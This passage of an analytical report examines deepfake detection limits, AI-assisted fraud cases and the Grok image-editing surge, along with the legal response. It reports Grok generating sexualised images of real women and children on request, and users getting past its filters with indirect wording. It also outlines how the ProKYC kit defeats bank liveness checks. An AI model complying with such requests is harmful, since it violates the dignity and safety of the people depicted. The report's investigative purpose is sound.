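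Detection works best on familiar generators. A detector that has learned to spot the seams around a swapped face won't find any in a fully generated video. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best had an AUC of only 0.70 on fully generated videos, compared with 0.90 on a collection of face swaps and talking faces. Another fell from 0.94 to 0.50. On clips from Grok Imagine, it scored 0.21, so it usually rated the fakes as more authentic than the real footage.

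Retraining a detector can help a great deal, but unpredictably. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on videos from a single open-weight generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC on Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96, although it had never been trained on Veo clips. Its score on Kling 3.0 did not improve. Retraining on LTX 2.3 instead made the detector slightly worse on average.

Compression can also make synthetic videos harder to detect. Social media platforms shrink uploaded videos by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice, including faint patterns that some detectors need. Each repost can compress the file again. Liu and colleagues simulated repeated compression with settings measured from real uploads to TikTok, WhatsApp, X and other platforms. WaveRep, a detector that reads these patterns, had an AUC of 0.93 before compression and close to 0.5 (chance) after five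 rounds. Another detector, D3, which tracks changes between frames, was never very good, but its AUC stayed near 0.69 throughout. It also raised far more false alarms on genuine videos with common camera faults, such as a lens repeatedly refocusing.

On Liu and colleagues' 10,000 videos, none of 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes when set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos. That limit on false alarms is strict, but reasonable for anyone who has to accuse a customer or a witness of forgery.

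Results on media from actual platforms are less dramatic but still poor. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, collected clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. LAA-Net, a detector with 99% accuracy on a laboratory benchmark, was 69% accurate on these clips. In a separate test, the researchers added overlays like those users put on videos, and scrolling comments cut one detector's accuracy from 84.9% to 44.6%. Detectors that the team retrained on its own, more varied data generally did well on the platform clips, so outdated training material accounts for much of the failure.

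Commercial detectors have done better than open-source ones. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC in that test, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. According to *VendorBench-100* (2026), the commercial results were markedly below the vendors' marketing claims.

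Detection software looks more promising for audio. Müller and Choong's in-house detector was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the human players. But its accuracy fell to about 84% on voice generators built like language models, and the researchers warn that audio detectors, too, generalise poorly to systems they weren't trained on.

Asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to identify synthetic photographs. Tan and colleagues showed their photographs to four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None called a real photograph synthetic, but on average they identified only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

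### When most claims are genuine

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the files it flags. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims with photographs, of which 10 are fake. Its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine claims. It will flag 9.5 fakes on average, along with 49.5 of the 990 genuine claims, for a total of 59. The chance that a flagged claim is fake is therefore:

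$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 990} = \frac{9.5}{59} \approx 16\%$$

About five out of six flagged customers are honest. The detector is as accurate as it was in the laboratory, where half the files might be fake and 95% of its flags would be right. But genuine claims are so much more common than fakes that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the fakes do.

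The example also assumes favourable error rates for the detector. The next table repeats the calculation with the measured error rates of WaveRep on Liu and colleagues' compressed videos and of Tan and colleagues' lay participants. It assumes that both would have those same error rates on the insurer's claims.

| Who or what checks the claims | Fakes caught, out of 10 | Genuine claims flagged, out of 990 | Share of flags that are fake |
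|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| WaveRep, allowing 1% false alarms | 1.4 | 9.9 | 12% |
| Lay people looking at photographs | 6.5 | 354 | 2% |

A flag therefore justifies asking for the original file or inspecting the damaged item, but not refusing payment. If a second check had the same error rates as the example detector but made its mistakes independently, about 78% of the claims that failed both would be fake. That independence is hard to get by adding software of the same kind. Tan and colleagues found that their four AI models tended to make the same mistakes, while people's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models'. An insurer would probably learn more from having a person check the claim again than from using another chatbot.

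## How much fraud and impersonation relies on synthetic voice and video?

In February 2026, fraudsters persuaded Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, to send €95 million abroad. The account in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) comes from two unnamed sources. Molesini received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, the group that owns Fideuram, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller then confirmed the request in what sounded like the voice of a senior lawyer, which the sources said the fraudsters had copied with AI. Molesini told his finance department to make the transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

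Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad, who helped it recover about €53 million. About €36 million is still missing. These sums leave about €6 million unexplained, and both banks declined to comment. Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe. Neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation.

The best available count of frauds that use synthetic voice or video is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center. About 2% of the complaints mention AI, and that includes chatbot-written text as well as cloned voices and fake video.

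### Which steps of the Fideuram fraud needed AI?

Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) adds details from Corriere della Sera, which broke the story. The WhatsApp message was ordinary text sent under a false name. The sender claimed that technical problems kept Intesa from acting directly, so Fideuram had to send the money. The total was close to €100 million, a normal amount for this kind of operation at a bank that manages €450 billion. A fraudster who understood banking could write such a message unaided, and others could write it with help from a text-only chatbot.

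The phone call is the only step that clearly used AI. The caller posed as Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. A stranger would once have needed a rare talent for mimicry to pass as him, but voice cloning mainly requires recordings. Il Post points out that interviews, conferences and company videos supply these for anyone with a public profile. The clone convinced Molesini even though he knew Nastasi personally, unlike the listeners in the laboratory tests of cloned voices, who didn't know the real speakers.

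Emails followed that seemed to come from the law firm, with details of the companies and accounts to pay. Disguising an email's sender is an old trick. Molesini then asked the chief financial officer to start the transfers, so the bank's staff were carrying out a real order from their chairman. Moving the money through foreign accounts and into cryptocurrency didn't need AI either.

The cloned voice may still have been decisive, because it made a second person, on a second channel, seem to confirm the message. But companies lose billions of dollars a year to similar frauds in which nobody reports a cloned voice, so the scheme might have worked without one.

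### The minister's voice and the Arup video call

A year earlier, scammers had called some of Italy's richest people, imitating the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or posing as his staff. According to Bloomberg's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation*, they asked for money to ransom Italians imprisoned or kidnapped in Iran and Syria. Iran had just freed the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala, which made the story more believable. A ransom request also gives the target a reason to act quickly and tell no one.

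The targets included the fashion designer Giorgio Armani, Prada's Patrizio Bertelli, Pirelli's Marco Tronchetti Provera and Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan. Moratti confirmed that he had paid. Reuters reports that he sent nearly €1 million and later got it back.

The minister scheme depended more on the voice than the Fideuram fraud did. Fideuram's chairman received a consistent set of messages, including a call and emails, in a business where large transfers are routine. The business leaders received an unusual request, apparently from a politician, and the voice was the main reason to believe it. That may be why only one of the four named targets is known to have paid. Convincing impersonations can also fail. Bloomberg describes a 2024 attempt in which a scammer posing as Ferrari's chief executive asked another executive to prepare a large transfer for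 a deal in China. The call made the executive suspicious, and Ferrari lost nothing.

In the older Arup case, from early 2024, the fraudsters used video. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction and suspected something was wrong. He changed his mind after seeing a familiar face on a video conference, where a deepfake of the chief financial officer confirmed the request, according to Il Post. This meets the defence test because a video call used to be a reasonable way to settle such doubts.

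Reported losses vary even for this famous case. The usual figure is $25 million, but *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) gives $3.2 million for what appears to be the same fraud.

### What the FBI counted in 2025

The FBI published its first tally of AI-related complaints for 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, out of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in total. The shares are:

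$$\frac{22{,}364}{1{,}008{,}597} \approx 2.2\% \qquad \frac{\$893\text{ million}}{\$20{,}877\text{ million}} \approx 4.3\%$$

The average AI-related complaint therefore involved a larger loss:

$$\frac{\$893{,}346{,}472}{22{,}364} \approx \$39{,}900$$

The average loss across all complaints was about $20,700. The average for AI-related complaints was nearly twice that, mostly because a larger share of them involved investment fraud, where losses are very large. Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-related losses and 41% of losses overall. Without it, the average is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints. Within investment fraud, the averages are about $145,000 and $118,500. These smaller gaps might not be due to AI either, since people who lost more may write longer complaints and so be more likely to mention AI.

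The table shows the crime types most relevant to impersonation. Business email compromise is the FBI's term for frauds like the one at Fideuram, in which criminals use email accounts, phone numbers or virtual meetings to get a business to transfer money.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
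| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

The FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, but those 13,496 account for about 89% of the losses.

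Complaints that did not mention AI accounted for about 99% of the money lost to business email compromise. Fideuram's loss, about $108 million before any recovery, was more than three times the year's AI-related losses in that category. A single successful call can take more money than a year of smaller cases, so Fideuram is a poor guide to the typical case.

The FBI's figure for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble and asks for money, comes closest to measuring losses from cloned voices alone. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025, about 0.6% of the AI-related total. Most of the remaining losses involve a mix of text, voice and video. In investment scams, for instance, criminals use AI both to run thousands of differently worded conversations and to make celebrity videos, and the FBI's total doesn't separate the two.

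The FBI's $893 million tally could be too low because many victims never realize AI was used, especially when the fake is convincing. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI itself warned the figures could be understated, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the total "a floor, not a ceiling".

The FBI says the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall demonstrates that many victims don't realise the extent to which AI may be involved. That doesn't follow, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers did not use AI.

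The tally could also be too high. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence, which doesn't prove that anyone used AI. A person who lost money to a bogus "AI trading robot" could count, even if the robot never existed and a human wrote every message. Investment fraud makes up most of the total, so such cases could inflate it considerably. A victim may also mistake a convincing human impostor for AI. Because the errors run in both directions, the true losses from fraud that used AI could be higher or lower than $893 million.

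In March 2026 Interpol estimated that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, according to *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026), an article on the security news site Dark Reading. This estimate has a similar problem, because the richest and best-organised gangs may be the first to adopt AI, and much of the difference would then exist without it.

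### Officials, celebrities and faces on camera

The Crosetto calls are the clearest recent case of fraudsters cloning an official's voice for money. In the United States, the FBI warned in May 2025 that someone was impersonating senior officials in a malicious messaging campaign, and in December that the campaign was continuing. Government impersonation is common even without AI, and only 260 of the 32,424 complaints about it in 2025 mentioned AI.

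A fake video endorsement on social media or in a group chat only has to make an investment look respectable. The victim doesn't have to believe that a famous person is calling. In July 2025 the FBI warned American investors about fraudulent "investment clubs" on social media and messaging apps. It describes such clubs using AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures. Investment club scams led to about 1,600 complaints and $160 million in losses that year. The bureau does not say how many victims saw a fake video or whether it persuaded them.

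The FBI describes impostors in video job interviews whose lips don't quite match their speech, or whose coughs can be heard but not seen. Their aim generally appears to be access to the employer's computer network, which makes the losses hard to count. The $12.6 million in the table is a poor measure of these losses because the FBI defines employment fraud as a crime against people who think they have been given a real job, which excludes companies that hire impostors.

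Those mismatched lips also hint that the applicant used one program for the voice and another for the face, or used only a voice changer. A system that generates sound and picture together should produce this mismatch less often. But the description is general and names no employer, so it may not reflect what impostors use now.

The evidence on identity checks is more detailed. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must confirm who their customers are, and many do it remotely. A new customer photographs an identity document, takes a selfie and turns their head on camera to show that they are a live person (a liveness check). At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who tracks criminal groups for TD Bank, demonstrated a kit called ProKYC that defeats this procedure. Seals reports that Nigerian scam rings use it.

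The older version of ProKYC uses any photograph and stolen personal details to produce a passport for a person who doesn't exist and a video of that person moving their head. It can also imitate a phone's camera feed, so the bank's software receives the prepared video as if it were live. This defeats the same check as live face-swapping, in which software replaces a real person's face as they move.

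Better detection has made this basic approach less successful, so sellers now offer versions with workflows that follow a particular exchange's sequence of requests. If the exchange asks for a selfie with the document, the kit generates one, with a desk or keyboard in the background. It also adds false location data, so a picture supposedly taken in Sydney appears to come from there.

American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* reports that everything needed to beat a bank's identity check costs less than $300 and works within minutes. The kit easily meets the cost test, and it meets the defence test because turning one's head on camera was once reasonable evidence of a live customer. But a demonstration can't show how many accounts criminals have opened this way. Part of the weakness is also that banks can't reliably tell a phone's camera from software imitating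 one. If they could, even a perfect fake video would be much less useful.

### Do any-to-any models drive this?

The evidence so far doesn't show that these frauds rely mainly on any-to-any models. Reports on the three best-known cases don't name the product that made the fake voice or face. Where investigators have identified general-purpose models, criminals were using them mainly for text.

| Case or software | What the AI did | Underlying model identified |
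|---|---|---|
| Arup (2024) | Faked participants in a video call | None |
| Italian minister calls (2025) | Copied a voice | None |
| Fideuram (2026) | Copied a voice | None |
| ProKYC | Created faces, documents and liveness videos | None |
| Editone | Wrote replies and cloned voices | None |
| KT and 007TG | Translated, wrote replies and monitored workers | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and others |

The last two rows describe software for scam compounds, the guarded sites in Southeast Asia where criminal groups hold thousands of trafficked workers and force them to defraud people online. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes what Huber showed at Black Hat. Translation software lets a worker who speaks one or two languages write to victims in others. Editone, which has built-in voice cloning, lets the operator load a profile of the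 victim and an invented persona, then suggests replies that fit both. Another program, similar to a salesperson's customer database, tracks how far each fraud has progressed and sets daily contact targets. Workers who miss those targets face punishment.

Huber stressed that these tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate the attack. The human worker still runs the conversation, using AI for different languages and persuasive phrasing.

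An earlier investigation of scam software, *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), found much the same. The nonprofit C4ADS and the Associated Press interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about their software, and C4ADS downloaded some of the tools and examined their source code. KT Smart Translation used four translation services built on language models, covering more than 100 languages. It also had a role-play chatbot based on GPT-4. Users could give the chatbot industry knowledge so that an untrained worker could pose as an expert. A program in the 007TG suite used more than 20 AI models to produce reports on employees' behaviour and track shifts in targets' emotions.

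This is good evidence about the tools that C4ADS could inspect. The rest of the table is largely empty because a phone call, unlike downloadable software, leaves nothing to inspect. Editone's voice cloning could come from a specialist company, an open-weight model or a large developer's any-to-any system, so the lack of named models is weak evidence that criminals aren't using any-to-any systems.

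The dates are stronger evidence, because Molesini took the call in February 2026, before the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0, Gemini Omni Flash or Gemini 4 Live, so the newest systems cannot have contributed. Older multimodal models such as GPT-4o could already produce speech, but the fraudsters didn't need one because specialist voice cloners were already available.

ProKYC, a dedicated fraud kit, comes closest to what an any-to-any model would add. A fraudulent applicant needs the same invented face in a passport, a video and a selfie, and ChatGPT and Gemini's image tools have become better at this kind of consistency. Combining media in one workflow clearly helps with this fraud, but criminals have already done it with a kit they can buy, so they don't need a single model that handles every medium.

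General-purpose systems could still become more important. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reports that criminals increasingly trade tools, prompts and access instead of developing their own AI. A new ability in a commercial model could therefore spread quickly once someone finds a way around its safeguards. *Progress Without Compass* (2026), from the UN crime research institute UNICRI, warns that stolen AI accounts give criminals anonymous access to systems with their safeguards disabled. Its claim that such systems can generate "any content imaginable" is an exaggeration, because disabling a filter doesn't make the model more capable.

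Live speech translation may be the most important capability to monitor. Scam compounds already use AI to get around the language barrier in text, and they could use a voice model to do the same on the phone. Replacing their workers altogether would probably save the gangs less than it would save a legitimate call centre, because the gangs already use forced labour.

### Would calling back stop it?

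Sceptics argue that calling back on a known number would stop most of these frauds. Fideuram's chairman knew the lawyer and could have called him, Arup's employee could have called the finance chief's office, and Moratti could have called the defence ministry. They blame the losses on weak procedures and think better voice cloning changes little.

The argument is sound only if the check reaches the right person. If Fideuram's finance department had called Molesini, he would have confirmed the order, because he had given it. Someone had to trace the request to its supposed source and call Intesa's chief executive or the lawyer. A rule that covers only the last step before payment would have missed the fraud, and staff may be reluctant to ask a chairman whether he has checked the request behind his order.

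People may also feel that they have already checked a message when the criminals supplied the confirmation. Arup's employee doubted a message but then saw what looked like his colleagues on video, and Molesini received a call that backed up the message. A useful rule for checking therefore has to exclude any call that the other side starts or arranges, however familiar the voice or face.

Criminals can sometimes take over the known number by persuading a mobile company to move it to their own phone. The FBI received only 971 complaints about this in 2025, so calling back is still worthwhile.

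A bigger limitation is that many victims have no trusted number to call. A bank has none for a customer opening a first account, and an investor cannot call the celebrity in an advertisement. In a romance scam, the number the victim knows belongs to the scammer. Calling back is most useful against business email compromise, government impersonation, fake tech support and distress calls. These account for about $62 million, or 7%, of the AI-related losses recorded by the FBI, so calling back could stop most of the frauds that make headlines without preventing most of the recorded losses.

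Delaying payments can help when nobody calls back. Jagtiani and colleagues argue that the main challenge is now to gain time to respond before the damage is done, rather than to predict fraud perfectly. Fideuram recovered as much as it did because it raised the alarm quickly. Il Post reports that a bank in China returned €40 million immediately, and that a receiving bank can block a transfer only while the money is still in the account. Holding large payments to new recipients for a day would give staff time to call back and banks time to stop the transfer.

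A one-day hold is less effective against investment fraud, where victims may keep paying willingly for months. Somebody has to reach them while they still believe in the scheme. The FBI says Operation Level Up, its programme against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

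## How has image editing by chatbot changed sexual harassment?

A sexual image can do harm even when everyone knows it is fake, so realism matters less in harassment than how easily a stranger can make the image and show it to the victim. Around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made both as easy as replying to a post on X, xAI's social network.

### From the launch to the June findings

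Grok has a public account on X that replies to users who address it. Gilmour (2026) reports in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* that X launched a feature for editing images with Grok on 29 December 2025. A user could ask Grok to put the woman in a photograph into a bikini, and the bot would post the result publicly.

The surge began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Grok had produced 311,762 images on X in the previous nine days. In the next nine it produced more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times). Users asked Grok to undress women and children, pose them sexually or drench them in fluids. By 7 January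 some were asking for women in swastika bikinis, and Futurism, a technology news site, reports that one target was a Holocaust survivor.

X restricted the feature in steps. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited image generation on X to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still undress people in images, and the feature was still free on Grok's website. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. PBS described part of this restriction as geo-blocking, which applied only where such pictures are illegal.

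These limits did not cover Grok's separate app or website. On X, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Reuters reporters also gave Grok photographs and told it that the people in them had not agreed to the editing, and in some cases that they were timid or had survived abuse. In the second round of the test, Grok still produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes.

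By June the problem had shrunk and changed. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes an investigation by WIRED, which looked through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women, including the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some looked like photographs, while others were obviously synthetic. Users often got past the filters by describing a scene indirectly instead of using explicit words. Researchers told WIRED that the new filters appeared to have reduced the "undressing" of real people, and users on deepfake forums were complaining about them. But Grok keeps images private by default, so WIRED could see only what users had chosen to share.

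### Three million images, and 101 of children

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The centre took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder. The centre then scaled both figures up to the full total:

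$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62\text{ million} \approx 3.0\text{ million}$$

$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.62\text{ million} \approx 23{,}300$$

The exact published figure for children is 23,338, which looks far more precise than it is. If the sample was simple and random, another sample of the same size would probably have contained a somewhat different number of such images. The usual 95% margin of error for a small count like this is about twice its square root:

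$$101 \pm 1.96\sqrt{101} \approx 101 \pm 20$$

The margin of error is roughly plus or minus 20%, which gives a range of 18,800 to 27,900 images. The margin for the estimate of three million is about 1%, because that estimate is based on nearly 13,000 sampled images.

Labelling errors could matter as much as chance. If the analysis wrongly counted one in a thousand of the other images as showing a sexualised child, it would add about 20 false cases to the 101. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, especially for teenagers.

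The centre defines "sexualised" broadly, covering images of people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not examine the original photographs, the prompts or whether anyone had consented. Its three million images could therefore include pictures of invented women, users' edits of their own pictures, and holiday photographs in which the person was already wearing a bikini. The figure is an estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted, and the number of victims could be much lower.

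Some later accounts leave out these distinctions. IBTimes UK refers to three million "explicit" images, although many probably showed swimwear. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of an estimated range, and a picture that is sexualised under the centre's definition may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

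The New York Times made its own, more conservative estimate of 1.8 million.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok produced | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Sexualised images of women |
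| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million |

The two extra days explain little of the gap, since 65% of 4.4 million would still be about 2.9 million. Nor does the larger sample explain it, because the centre's sampling error was already tiny. Most of the gap seems to arise because the Times counted only images of women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the centre's images showed women, which is close to the Times's figure. The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its journalists then checked a selection by hand. The two teams used different methods and still broadly agree on the number of sexualized images of women, which makes the scale of the surge hard to dispute. The Times didn't publish a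 separate estimate for children, so the centre's figure for them has no such support.

### The model, the developer and the platform

The surge required an image model that could change a person's clothes while keeping her face and surroundings, but that ability cannot explain the surge, because competitors had it too. Their systems often, but not always, refused such requests. When Reuters gave systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta the same prompts it had given Grok, they refused and warned the user about non-consensual content. In WIRED's later test, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the prompts, while Google's Gemini rejected one and complied with another, producing an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

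xAI chose to allow more. It offered Grok with "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, and Musk said that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film. A rule that permits nudity for invented people but not for real ones is harder to enforce than a ban on all nudity, because the system must work out whether a person exists. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X was also able to reduce the flood within about two weeks of the launch, which suggests that it could have imposed at least some of the same limits beforehand.

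Connecting the bot to a social network also made harassment easier and more public. A person using an older "nudify" app, which turns a photograph of someone clothed into a fake nude, had to find the app, upload a picture, save the result and post it somewhere. With Grok, one public request replaced all these steps. The bot could post the image in the same thread as the woman's photograph, so she and her followers were likely to see it. Other users could also see exactly what to ask for, and each picture encouraged more requests.

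The timing supports this explanation. The feature was available on 29 and 30 December, but the number of images rose sharply only after Musk's posts on the 31st. A new feature might have spread quickly anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that Musk caused the surge. When X limited its public bot to paying users, the count of public images fell even though the website remained free. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the activity moved to the website and app, where outsiders couldn't count it.

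Dedicated services such as the Telegram bot of 2020 had made this kind of abuse common before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual media, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted more images than that on an average day in early January. The comparison is rough because the forum's videos were sexual deepfakes that people had made and collected over years, while many of Grok's pictures showed a woman in a bikini. Neither count includes private output from nudify apps.

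Dedicated sites still exist. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that one in six women members appear in or have some association with deepfake pornography, though the association is often indirect. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time, or about 3% of the women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify tool next to a politician's biography or portrait, so a harasser has little work to do even without Grok. Others appeared only in leftover search results, some of which may never have led to an image.

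Chatbot editing clearly meets the cost test, even compared with nudify apps, because people could use a service they already had open. It also comes close to meeting the novelty test, because users could make the image and confront the victim with it in a single public act. But that novelty came from the social network, and a simple nudify program connected to the same account could have done much the same. The case is weaker on the defence test, because nudify apps, which work from ordinary pictures, had already defeated the partial protection people once got from keeping intimate photographs private.

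### What happens to the people in the pictures

The woman in one of the Grok images wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January and said she had not given permission. A request like hers can fail even when the image is obviously fake and the law is clear, and blocking new images does not remove those already online. Gilmour reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in the centre's sample were still public on X on 15 January, a day after the company announced its broader block.

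The targets included influencers, musicians, actresses and ordinary users. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of her. According to the Riverfront Times, some were made from photographs taken when she was 14. The newspaper also describes a California class action whose plaintiffs allege that Grok turned family photographs into child abuse material. In another case, a stepfather allegedly generated about 7,000 images of a child from one photograph. These are claims in lawsuits, but the last one shows why counting source photographs would give a very different total from counting generated images.

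Children are often targeted by someone they know, such as a classmate with a school photograph. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In the worst-affected countries, this was about one child in 25, or one in a typical classroom. Like other surveys of this abuse, these miss victims who never found out. A child who does find out has to keep seeing the people who made and shared the picture, and those people will still have seen it even if a teacher explains that it is fake.

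Video is growing faster than still images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed about 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law. The increase is about 265-fold, partly because the 2024 count was so small. The charity counts only what its analysts find, so the figure is a minimum and can also rise when they look in new places. But better searching alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, and video generators improved greatly in 2025.

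Those videos don't show that Grok or any other mainstream chatbot was responsible. Grok's editing feature appeared on X only near the end of the year, and offenders can tune open-weight models on their own computers, where no company's filter applies. A safer Grok would do much more to prevent casual harassment than to hinder these offenders.

### The law in December 2026

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. According to the law firm Katten, the Act treats an AI image that a user shares on a social network like any other post. But the Act doesn't cover a chatbot service if people can interact only with the bot, the bot doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

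Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reached no findings by its 14 October update. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography and focused on X's duties concerning illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block the service.

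The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. One issue is whether X should have submitted a special risk report before adding Grok's features, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). This case was also still open in early December. Ireland's data protection authority is separately investigating whether X processed people's personal data lawfully. Canada's Privacy Commissioner has finished investigating and concluded that xAI broke privacy law by launching without appropriate safeguards and had not shown that its later safeguards worked.

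Removal duties apply after someone has posted an image. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act in the United States has required platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Shultz and colleagues report that Britain now has a 48-hour rule too, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

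The American law's 48-hour removal deadline helps a victim who has found one image on one cooperative site, but it would have done little to contain the January surge. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the average at 190 images a minute. At that rate, Grok would have made about 547,000 more in 48 hours. The law also defines intimate images by nudity and sexual conduct, so it probably wouldn't cover many of the bikini pictures.

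### Did Europe need a ban?

The EU's ban on nudification tools, an addition to its AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic media showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

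A provider breaks the EU ban on AI nudification apps if its system is intended to make the banned images. The provider of a general-purpose system also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct reported misuse. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. An organisation using the system is liable only if it uses it in order to make such images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

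Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule. X had produced three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and none mentioned Grok, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X already had to assess Grok because it is part of X's service or a related system, and that the Commission should say so clearly. Vergnolle also argues that if regulators can't enforce the law in a case involving child abuse images, they are unlikely to enforce it against more disputed harms such as disinformation. The US administration is also pressing them to enforce it less.

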